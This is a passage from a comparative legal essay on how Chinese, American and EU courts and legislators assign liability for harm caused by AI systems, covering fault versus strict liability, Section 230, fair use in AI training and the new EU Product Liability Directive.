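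There is also an exception for obvious wrongs, though not in the Opinions themselves. People's Court Daily's *Technology Is Not a "Get-Out Card"* (2026) describes a discussion of the draft by the SPC's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body. Members said that companies could not take profits without responsibility, and that courts might still apply article 1197 of the Civil Code. That article, which lawyers call the red-flag rule, makes an online service jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights and did nothing. One member wanted judges to restrain developers' impulse to profit and push developers to take more responsibility for safety.

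The drafters stated this position in a commentary, not in an article. A family suing over a death would have to find it there and persuade a judge to extend a rule about websites and their users to a model's own answers. Their argument would be fairly strong if earlier users had reported the same dangerous advice.

### Who has to produce the records

Developers got less protection on evidence. In a copyright suit, the owner must first show that the AI system generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then give evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates (Liu Yan, 2026, *Top Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*). Li Jian, head of the SPC's intellectual property division, justified this by pointing out that only the developer can obtain this evidence.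 *Top Court Clarifies Rules for AI Intellectual Property Cases* (An, 2026) quotes Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who considers this the boldest part of the document.

Li's reason applies at least as well to someone injured by a chatbot, since the developer also holds the records of its safety tests. But the SPC wrote this duty for copyright owners. An injured patient would have to rely on a more general rule, which Cheng describes: if a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents or data in its possession, the court may accept the other side's account of what they would prove. To use this rule, the patient would have to know roughly what records exist, which is a serious obstacle for someone with no access to the company.

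Victims of road accidents are better placed. Courts can require whoever controls a vehicle's data to supply genuine and complete event records.

### Cars stay under strict liability

Most cars with automated functions offer only driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. In some crashes the system has switched itself off about a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge. *"Passing the Buck in an Emergency" Becomes History* (Liu Xi, 2026) describes the SPC's response. Under the ordinary product liability rules, a maker or seller is liable for harm from a defective vehicle. If a defect and a driver's mistake together cause an injury, the victim can claim against both the driver and the maker or seller.

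Shen Weixing, who directs an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, explained to CCTV News how liability is divided in *AI Disputes Now Have a Judicial Yardstick* (2026). Each side pays according to its responsibility, or half each if the court cannot tell. If a crash causes 2 million yuan of harm, a maker whose defect accounts for 60% of it pays 1.2 million, and a maker whose share cannot be established pays 1 million. The maker is still liable even if the driver should have been watching. Buyers can also sue over advertising that exaggerates what a car can do.

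Drivers also remain exposed to liability. The SPC held in a guiding criminal case from February 2026 that a driver who switches on driver assistance is still the one driving. A draft revision of the traffic law, sent to the national legislature in August, would make manufacturers of self-driving cars responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated system is active.

In Legal Daily's *Translating the Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Sun Haoliang defends this division between kinds of AI. Sun argues that product liability should apply to self-driving cars because they act directly on people's bodies and property, and that judges should consider the car's purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user had. Generative AI, in Sun's view, mainly produces digital information and does not directly cause bodily harm, and fault liability keeps heavy obligations from suppressing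 innovation. However, a man who stays at home with a blood clot because a chatbot told him to rest has also suffered a bodily injury. His own decision to stay home matters for causation, but it's not obvious why it should also determine whether he must prove carelessness.

### Relief for open-source developers

The Opinions make their clearest concession to industry on open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify. Courts are to give its developers "appropriate" relief from liability, taking account of the licence, their safety measures and what they disclosed. If a developer gives away code modules for building AI software and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a court may find it not liable when somebody else uses them to infringe a right. According to An, the drafters reasoned that such developers earn nothing from licensing and usually cannot control later users.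 Shen describes the relief as a way to encourage innovation.

Many developers may not qualify yet. In Huxiu's *How Should Open-Source AI Disclose Its Risks to Escape Liability?* (2026), the lawyer You Yunting looked at the licences of four leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. All four had standard disclaimers, but none explained the model's functions or dangers. The lawyer expects the companies to rewrite the licences.

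For serious AI harm, this provision could matter more than the default rule of fault liability. If someone strips the safeguards from a free model and uses it to help build a weapon, the attacker probably can't pay damages, and the developer is the only party that could. A paragraph disclosing the risks might then protect the developer, although the SPC attached the relief to modules, and a court could decide that a complete model is more than a module. Judges also keep their discretion, because the SPC wrote that they "may" excuse the developer. The provision does not require a higher standard of disclosure as the possible harm grows, but a judge could require one under the principle that liability should reflect the size of the risk.

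### The language of promotion

Six months earlier, in March 2026, SPC president Zhang Jun had described the courts' record to the national legislature in similar terms. He said they had accurately grasped the "margin for error" in technological innovation, as Dang (2026) reports in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*. The work report cited one unnamed case, in which a court held that a generative AI error infringed no rights because the developer had exercised due diligence and caused no actual harm. This sounds like Liang's case. If it is, the SPC illustrated its tolerance for error with a claim that would have failed against any defendant, and it left out the question of whether a chatbot is a product.

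Courts have also promoted AI by creating rights in what it produces. The first case in the Beijing Internet Court's *Typical Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concerns a portrait of a young woman at dusk, which the claimant, Li, made in 2023 with the image generator Stable Diffusion by choosing a model, writing prompts and adjusting settings. The defendant, Liu, cropped out Li's watermark and used the image to illustrate an article. The court found that Li's choices showed intellectual effort and personal judgement, and held that the image was a work of art under copyright law. People have more reason to use AI image tools if they can own the results.

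A year later the SPC declined to adopt that position for the whole country, although the Beijing court had published its ruling on AI images as a model. The SPC left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether developers may train models on other people's works without permission. An summarises the drafters' account of the disagreement over training. Supporters of training without permission compared it with human learning and said that the cost of licensing millions of works would hold back AI. Opponents answered that models can reproduce works or compete with them, and that the existing exceptions in copyright law do not cover training. The SPC did not decide the training question in the industry's favour, even though promotion was one of its stated principles and the industry had a great deal of money at stake.

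The platform rulings fit even less well with the idea that courts promote innovation. Ding describes a Guangzhou judgment that made an AI provider pay for infringing images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and the Hangzhou Internet Court refused an image platform the safe harbour in another Ultraman case. The court that worried about chilling AI in Liang's case was therefore willing to hold an AI company liable when a copyright owner could identify a protected character and copies of it.

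### Rules that favour the people AI harms

Victims have done best where AI imitates a particular person. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled, in China's first case on AI-generated voices, that recreating someone's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights, according to Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*. The SPC has now made this national guidance. Under article 4, anyone who uses AI without a person's consent to make and publish a recognisable likeness of them, or trains AI on their voice to produce a recognisable copy, infringes their rights. Relatives can sue over unauthorised digital versions of the dead.

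The SPC also gave victims faster and larger remedies. A woman who finds fabricated sexual images of herself online can seek an injunction requiring the user or the AI provider to act before the case is decided, if waiting would do her irreparable harm. Consumers can claim punitive damages from a seller who fraudulently uses AI to impersonate a celebrity. People's Court Daily's *People First, AI for Good* (2026) sets out a rule against businesses using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices.

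Most of these rules fall on people who use AI to do something wrong, not on the companies that build it. That is consistent with supporting the industry, because AI companies also benefit when the public trusts AI. Claims against developers for their models' own mistakes are a better test of whether courts favor the industry, and a developer has lost at least one such case. People's Court Daily discusses Liang's case alongside another hallucination case, in which a system invented criminal charges and the court held the provider liable. Invented charges damage a person's reputation, whereas Liang could not prove any loss.

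### Scholars on fault

Shen told CCTV News that the biggest dispute in drafting the Opinions was whether rules would obstruct technology and industry. Shen argued that clear rules help companies move faster, and that developers need not fear paying for every accident under fault liability. Cheng Xiao acknowledged that Chinese scholars disagree sharply about which rule should govern generative AI. Xiao Wan's comment on Liang's case was partly a reply to those who want strict product liability.

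Medicine shows why some scholars doubt the default. In *The Influence of AI on Liability Principles for Medical Damage*, Liu Ruishuang (2025) accepts that the traditional rules work while a doctor remains in charge and the AI does not alter the chain of causation. But Liu argues that keeping those rules once a highly autonomous system does alter the chain would upset the balance between doctors and patients. Liu proposes a statute that sets specific duties for operators of medical AI and a standard for what a reasonable AI would do. A patient could then point to a breached duty instead of reconstructing an engineering team's decisions. This would also answer Fang's complaint, at least in medicine, though someone would have to write the standard and keep it up to date.

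The same problem is more serious in criminal law, where an engineer convicted of negligence can go to prison. In *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua, asks what a developer must have been able to foresee before a court can convict it over an accident. Requiring foresight of the specific accident would be too strict, because AI systems fail in ways nobody predicted, but a vague sense of unease would be too little, because almost any new technology causes that. Zhou settles on foresight of a low-level danger that nobody could specify exactly, and presents this as the way to encourage innovation while avoiding major accidents.

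The main question for Zhou is then whether the developer could have controlled and avoided the risk. The developer must gather information about possible dangers and make a reasonable, systematic plan against them in advance, by the standards of the technology at the time. This duty could be quite demanding. In Liang's case, the Hangzhou court gave developers' limited foresight as a reason not to hold them strictly liable. Under Zhou's theory, a developer that could not predict a fatal answer might still be criminally negligent if it knew that its chatbot sometimes gave dangerous medical advice and had no plan for it. But Zhou also insists on limits to punishment and accepts that society permits some risks.

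The SPC's instruction on criminal cases is more protective of innovation. The SPC told judges to punish the deliberate use of AI for crime severely, but to treat innovative conduct in AI research and application with caution. It did not say whether skipping a known safety measure to release a product sooner counts as innovative conduct.

### How much the official language reveals

Chinese judges and officials put their industrial policy in writing, so explicit reasoning about innovation is easier to find in China than almost anywhere else. It is much harder to predict from that reasoning who will win a case. The SPC's instruction to support innovation applies to every AI dispute, including those that AI companies lose, so it cannot explain a particular result. In the rulings described here, the developer won where the claimant could show no loss, and AI companies lost where a character had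 been copied or a crime invented. Proof of harm explains that pattern at least as well as concern for the industry does, although a handful of cases could fit many explanations.

Courts also choose which of their rulings the public hears about. The Hangzhou Internet Court announced Liang's case on its social media account, but had not published the full judgment when Song and Wang wrote in January 2026. Courts also select which cases to present as typical cases, and they use work reports to account for their performance to the legislature that oversees them. Such documents are good evidence of what senior judges want lower courts to do, but weak evidence of what happens to ordinary claimants, who may settle or give up when they learn that they must prove fault.

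None of these rulings on generative AI involved a death or a physical injury. When a Chinese judge hears such a claim against a chatbot's developer, both sides will be able to cite article 2 of the Opinions, the developer for its tolerance of failure and the family for its instruction to match liability to the size of the risk.

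## How American courts have handled the argument from innovation

American judges have no equivalent of China's Supreme People's Court telling them to support innovation. To cite an industry's growth as a reason for a ruling, they have to base it on a statute, a precedent or their own view of good policy. The most important statute is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996.

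### What Congress chose

Congress was reacting to the courts. In 1995 a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, because it moderated its message boards and so acted like a publisher. Under that reasoning, a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen recounts Congress's worry about such decisions in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

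Section 230's main rule is that nobody who provides or uses an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A service gets no protection for information it creates itself, and the statute counts as a creator anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

Congress also gave its reasons in Section 230. It found that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation" and made it national policy to promote the internet's continued development. A judge who cites the internet's growth in a Section 230 case can therefore attribute that policy to Congress.

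Congress did not use the word "immunity" in the statute or include a rule for a service that knows a post is false and leaves it up.

### What the judges added in Zeran

In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. The ads gave the first name and phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran called AOL repeatedly over four days while abusive calls kept coming, according to the Internet Law Treatise's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*. The Digital Media Law Project reports that AOL removed the posts but did not publish a retraction, and that similar messages appeared for weeks. Zeran sued for negligence and defamation.

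Zeran's best argument was that AOL was a distributor. In ordinary defamation law, a newsstand is not liable for a libel it doesn't know about, but it may be liable if it keeps selling the paper after learning of the libel. Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, and he had told AOL about the posts.

In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and its neighbours, rejected the argument that Section 230 left online services liable as distributors once they had notice of a defamatory post. Chief Judge Wilkinson reasoned that defamation law treats a distributor with notice as a kind of publisher, so the statute's protection for publishers already covered distributors. He also argued that liability based on notice would defeat the statute's purpose. A service carrying millions of messages would have to investigate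 every complaint quickly, and because it could be liable only for leaving a post up, it would remove almost anything people complained about. It would also have a reason not to look for harmful posts, since finding one would count as notice.

Wilkinson cited Congress's statements about the internet's growth and treated lawsuits as a form of government regulation. But his main concern was that liability would chill speech, and innovation was a supporting reason. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)* likewise emphasises Congress's purpose of protecting free speech online, along with the statute's plain language.

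Congress decided that online services should not be liable as publishers for other people's words, and the court held that this protects a service even when it knows about the harm. The court's reading of the text is reasonable, but it isn't the only plausible one. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that Congress may well have meant to leave distributor liability alone. A House committee endorsed *Zeran* in a 2002 report, though committee reports are not law. The SPC's 2026 notice rule for generated content is close to what Zeran himself asked for, so China, which openly promotes its AI industry, now gives a defamed person a claim that American law denies against the operator of a message board.

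### Where the immunity stops now

Most courts outside the Fourth Circuit followed *Zeran*, although it did not bind them. Judges then applied its approach, which came from a case about prank advertisements, to much more serious harm. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Rohingya refugees who blamed Facebook for helping to spread the hatred behind mass killings in Myanmar. According to *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the refugees asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no such immunity. The judges refused and ruled that Section 230 blocked the claim, though they criticised the statute. Section 230 may not have changed who won, because the trial judge had already ruled that the refugees sued too late.

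The protection also remains strong in more ordinary cases. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that a California federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent investment advertisements because the victims had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads.

Courts have found limits to Section 230's protection where the claim concerns something the company did itself. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a crash at over 100 miles an hour. Their claim was about the filter itself and did not depend on anything a user had posted. In 2024 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, went further. In a case about a ten-year-old girl who died copying a video, it held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression. Masnick and Beadon complain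 in *section 230*, on the technology blog Techdirt, that courts have been weakening the law for years.

A recent example is *California v. Meta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 10 August 2026. Thousands of plaintiffs, including states and school districts, had sued Meta and other companies over addictive design. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed. Meta wanted to appeal immediately, which it could do only if Section 230 protected it from having to go through a lawsuit at all.

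In 2026, Nguyen held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not free a company from being sued. She contrasted it with the law that protects suppliers of emergency vaccines, in which Congress wrote that they "shall be immune from suit and liability". Meta also relied on the policy statements that Wilkinson had used in *Zeran* in 1997 to support a broad reading of Section 230. Nguyen quoted them, including the one about the internet's continued development, and found nothing in them that implied a right to avoid trial.

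Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, replies for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that Meta can afford long lawsuits and smaller services can't. The EFF also thinks the ruling contradicts the statute's text and policy goals. This version of the innovation argument concerns the cost of litigation rather than the size of the judgment. The worry about cost is reasonable but narrower than it sounds, because trial judges can still dismiss a barred claim at the outset. The ruling took away the companies' power to stop a case by appealing when a judge refuses to dismiss it. Plaintiffs can meanwhile keep seeking the company's records, which they would need to prove carelessness.

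### Does it cover what an AI writes?

Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot depends on whether its answer counts as someone else's information. A company could argue that the model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. That argument is plausible for an AI search tool that quotes a website word for word, but weak for the chatbot that told the patient with a blood clot to rest, because the developer seems at least partly responsible for creating that sentence. Nguyen repeated that services remain liable for content they create.

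At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated poetry. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, its two main authors, have said that they did not mean it to cover generative AI. These statements don't bind a court, and as of December 2026 no appeals court appears to have decided whether it does. The R Street Institute calls Section 230's future uncertain for this reason. It credits the law's liability shield with much of the success of an American digital economy now worth $4.9 trillion, but it doesn't separate the shield's effect from that of cheap capital or a large home market.

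AI companies can also win without Section 230. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. The journalist who received the answer did not believe it, and Walters could show no loss. The judge also thought that finding OpenAI negligent merely because its model can make mistakes would amount to strict liability. These reasons came from ordinary defamation law. The case is much like Liang's in Hangzhou.

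### Innovation as a reason to allow copying

Section 230 has no effect on intellectual property law, so AI companies accused of copying books rely instead on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

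Fair use lets courts consider innovation. The Constitution gives Congress power over copyright in order to promote progress, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court weighed the public benefits of Google's copying when it held that reusing Java code in Android was fair use. An AI company that appeals to progress in a fair-use case is therefore making an argument the law recognizes, but negligence law does not obviously recognize the same argument.

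Two judges of the federal trial court in San Francisco considered the argument in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, writers sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup held that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. When the writers objected that Claude would produce competing books, Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write also produces competitors. But he held that keeping the library of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle.

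Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. Meta also won, but Chhabria thought Alsup had brushed aside the most important harm, which was that an AI model could flood the market with cheap books and reduce what human authors earn. Chhabria called this market dilution and expected it to defeat fair use in many cases. The thirteen authors who sued Meta lost because they offered almost no evidence of it.

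| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied material | Books | Books | Summaries of court rulings |
| Was training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on this evidence | No |
| Harm from competing output | Not a harm copyright prevents | Potentially decisive | Decisive, since Ross was a direct competitor |
| Later history | Settled | | Affirmed on appeal, September 2026 |

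Chhabria also answered the innovation argument directly, calling it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology. He reasoned that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, so they would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as badly as they said. In his view, a ruling against fair use puts a price on training but does not forbid it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement fits this view, since the company kept growing. His argument is weaker for start-ups, which might be unable to pay what Meta easily could.

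Judge Chhabria was the most dismissive of the innovation argument, yet he ruled for the AI company in *Kadrey*.

### Ross and its appeal

The start-up Ross Intelligence built an AI search engine for lawyers. It hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its research service, Westlaw. Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

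In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas declined to decide before trial whether Ross's copying of Thomson Reuters headnotes to train its AI was fair use. He called it "perilous" for a court to choose between a creator and a copier, and left the public-benefit question to a jury. In February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Judge Bibas (2025) admitted that he had been wrong and held that Ross's copying of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. In a passage quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, he answered the innovation argument by saying that copyright encourages people to build useful things such as legal research tools. He added that only non-generative AI was before him.

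On appeal, Ross and its supporters pressed the industry's case hard. Ross's opening brief warned of "sweeping consequences for innovation", according to Law360. In March 2026 Ross told the judges that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon (Bloomberg Law, *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case*, 2026). It also relied on a Justice Department statement about AI, which Thomson Reuters said did not support Ross (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), filed by a group of innovators, argued that Bibas's ruling undermined the public interest in competition and innovation. At the June hearing, Ross's lawyer told the judges that the ruling put the core technology of the AI revolution in doubt (Third Circuit, *Thomson Reuters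 v. Ross*, 2026).

The Third Circuit was not persuaded by the argument from innovation in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. On 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) acknowledged that the case appeared, as Ross framed it, to concern the future of AI legal technology, but called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that new technology often features in copyright disputes and that courts regularly apply the old principles to it. Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair because it had used them for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner.

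The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It is binding only within the Third Circuit, and the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expected to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

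I don't read it as hostility to new companies. In April 2026 the same court held that UpCodes, an online database of building codes, had probably shown fair use in republishing technical standards that governments had written into law. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, UpCodes had a distinct purpose, telling people what the law is, and the standards' owner had not proved it lost its market. Thomson Reuters had stronger evidence of harm.

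Ross had shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, so by then no ruling could help it much. The shutdown supports the innovation argument better than anything in Ross's briefs, because it shows that litigation can close a small company years before a judge decides whether it did anything wrong.

Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, wrote on 5 November that American courts had not settled the larger question. In New York, OpenAI has asked a federal judge to rule for it without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights-holders, has filed a brief arguing that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* do not help OpenAI and that a market for training licences already exists. AI developers may also benefit from another Ninth Circuit ruling. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, reports that in September the judges refused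 to turn Section 1202, a narrow provision of the copyright statute, into a broad new source of liability.

*Bartz* should matter little to someone injured by a chatbot. It concerns a defence that exists only in copyright law, and a finding that training was fair use does not affect how carefully a developer must test its product.

### The free-speech defence

The First Amendment, which protects speech from the government, may matter much more than Section 230 in injury cases. American courts treat a damages award as government action, so a company can argue that making it pay for what its chatbot wrote would punish speech. The company can rely on its own rights as the designer, or on its users' right to receive information, without claiming that the chatbot has rights. This defence could cover text that the company's own system generates, where Section 230 is weakest, and Congress cannot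 repeal the First Amendment.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit ruling, is the precedent that helps developers most. Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked, and needed liver transplants. The court refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in a book because it feared inhibiting people who want to share them, and it held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A developer sued over a chatbot's medical advice would want the same treatment. But the developer trained the system that composed the answer, while the publisher in *Winter* only published someone else's book. The court also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its maker designed it to do.

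The protection has limits even for books. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals. Few AI developers would concede that, so *Rice* is less useful than it looks to someone harmed by an ordinary chatbot.

In 2025 the trial judge in *Garcia* declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but left the question open. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold the companies responsible. How far the free-speech defence extends probably depends on whether the claimant complains about the chatbot's design or its words, a distinction the *Garcia* judge also drew for product liability.

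The free-speech defence can look like innovation reasoning because people making either argument warn of a "chilling effect". In First Amendment law the phrase means that people will stop speaking, but Xiao Wan used it in Hangzhou to mean that companies will stop building. The defence would protect a century-old publisher as well as a new AI company, so a ruling that accepted it would be weak evidence that the judge wanted to help the AI industry.

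### Washington against the states

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by replacing state liability law with a federal rule. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked advisers to draft a bill that would displace state AI laws that conflicted with national policy, with an exception for child safety.

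A president can't cancel a state's law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Ordinary negligence law is harder to challenge than a statute about AI because it applies to everyone. The order did not stop Connecticut from passing its certification scheme in 2026. If Congress acts, a bill that displaced state "AI laws" might leave the patient's claim intact, while one that displaced state liability for AI systems would end it.

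### Whose reasons are they?

Section 230 treats a new technology more leniently than an older service that does the same thing. A newsstand that knows about a libel can be liable, but AOL was not. Meta accepted in *California v. Meta* that without Section 230 the law would treat it like a print publisher or a broadcaster. Congress chose this special treatment, but judges decided how far it went. I think Wilkinson's contribution was large, because a right to sue after notice would have changed thousands of later cases.

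Outside Section 230, I see little sign that American judges reduce liability because they personally want the industry to grow. Fair use lets them consider progress, and they have disagreed about what progress requires. Judge Bibas thought it required paying the people who write headnotes. The Ninth Circuit judges in the Rohingya case applied Section 230's protection even though they disliked it, which suggests that the statute constrained them.

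I'm not very confident in this account, because an opinion contains only the reasons a judge chose to publish. A judge who wanted to protect AI companies could rely on *Winter* or a narrow definition of "product" without mentioning that aim. Judge Bibas reached opposite conclusions on the same dispute within two years and could write a competent opinion for each, so fair use leaves room for preferences that a reader can't detect. In *Zeran*, the textual argument supports the result even without the references to the internet's growth, so the opinion doesn't show which reason persuaded the court.

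Many disputes also end without a ruling on the hardest question. Anthropic's settlement prevented an appeals court from reviewing Alsup's view of training, and a company facing a sympathetic victim can settle before a judge decides whether its chatbot is a product. Published opinions may therefore come disproportionately from cases that companies thought they could win. Checking this would require records of the settled claims, and companies usually keep settlement terms confidential.

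## How European Union courts and legislators share the weighing

American judges often have to decide how much weight to give an industry's growth. In the European Union, companies argue for that weight mainly before legislators. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert statement for a German parliamentary hearing, Wagner (2026) told members that it was too late to complain that new product liability rules would hamper innovation. Wagner said companies should have objected in Brussels, because Germany's task was to carry out an EU directive, not correct it. Some commenters on the German draft had raised the objection anyway.

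Wagner is right that legislators made the main decisions, but the directive leaves several important questions to judges, including whether it covers a chatbot's bad advice.

### Innovation in the Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction moved forward by one day.

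The legislators explained their reasons in a preamble, which guides judges but doesn't bind them. They described liability without fault as "the sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technology. China's SPC kept fault as the default for AI, partly out of concern for a young industry. The EU legislators expected liability without fault to help new technology, including AI, because companies would have clear rules and people would have the same protection whatever technology injured them.

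They also made three narrow concessions to innovation:

- The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.
- A product isn't defective merely because its maker or a rival later sells a better one, so a company can release a safer version without admitting that the old one was unsafe.
- A small software firm can agree with a manufacturer that uses its software that the manufacturer won't reclaim damages from it. The victim can still sue the manufacturer for the full loss.

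The EU's open-source exclusion is firmer than China's, where judges "may" excuse a developer, but it covers fewer companies. It does not cover developers that charge a price or collect personal data for purposes beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability, because both count as commercial activity. Judges will have to decide the harder case of a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian blogger who builds software, suspects that the business connection would matter more than the model being free.

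### A chatbot is a product, but its advice may not be

The directive counts software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, so it seems to cover chatbots. But its preamble excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books.

Wagner concludes that the *Krone* ruling on the horseradish poultice still applies. If a chatbot gave the same advice as the newspaper, Wagner argues, its maker would not be liable under product liability law, even if the advice harmed the user's health. Wagner thinks this is the right result because a test for defects is a poor way to balance free speech against a person's right to privacy and reputation.

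On this reading, the patient with the blood clot would have no strict liability claim over the sentence telling him to rest. There are good arguments against this reading. Unlike the newspaper, which printed a fixed text, a chatbot produces its answer by running software, and the preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Wagner's concern about reputation has less force in a case like the patient's, because the directive doesn't cover reputational harm. The Court in *Krone* relied heavily on the exclusion of services, which the new directive partly abandons by covering digital services built into products.

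The patient could also avoid the dispute by suing over the chatbot's design instead of its words, as *Garcia* allows in Florida. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point for the whole EU, and a case may not reach it for years.

### Which losses count

The directive covers the patient's heart damage, as well as death and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Wagner calls the property rule absurd because, if a defective product causes a crash, the owner of a private car can claim under the directive but the owner of a delivery van can't. The van owner needs another claim, usually one based on fault.

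Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves count as damage under the directive. Liang, who sued in Hangzhou over a wrong answer about a university campus, would have had no claim even if he had proved that he lost money.

For serious AI harm, the most important change in the new directive is its ban on capping a producer's total liability for injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The 1985 directive allowed such caps, and Germany set its cap at €85 million, which would have covered a tiny part of the damage from the $5 billion accident in the earlier example. An insolvent company may still leave victims with nothing, but the new directive allows states to compensate them through compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

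### Getting the evidence

A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the patient wouldn't have to rely only on his own records. Once he gave the court enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the conversation and his hospital notes, the court would have to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The developer might have to compile new documents that explain its data. If it refused, the court would presume that the product was defective.

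The SPC created a comparable duty to benefit copyright owners, while the EU's duty benefits injured people. The EU duty is a large change in some countries. Belgium's government has acknowledged that it goes beyond the country's existing procedure, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. However, judges must protect trade secrets, and a judge worried about the industry could cite proportionality and order very little.

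The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes.

The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its causal role, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or its causal role is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes proof hard. The developer can rebut all these presumptions, so they shift the burden of proof only partially.

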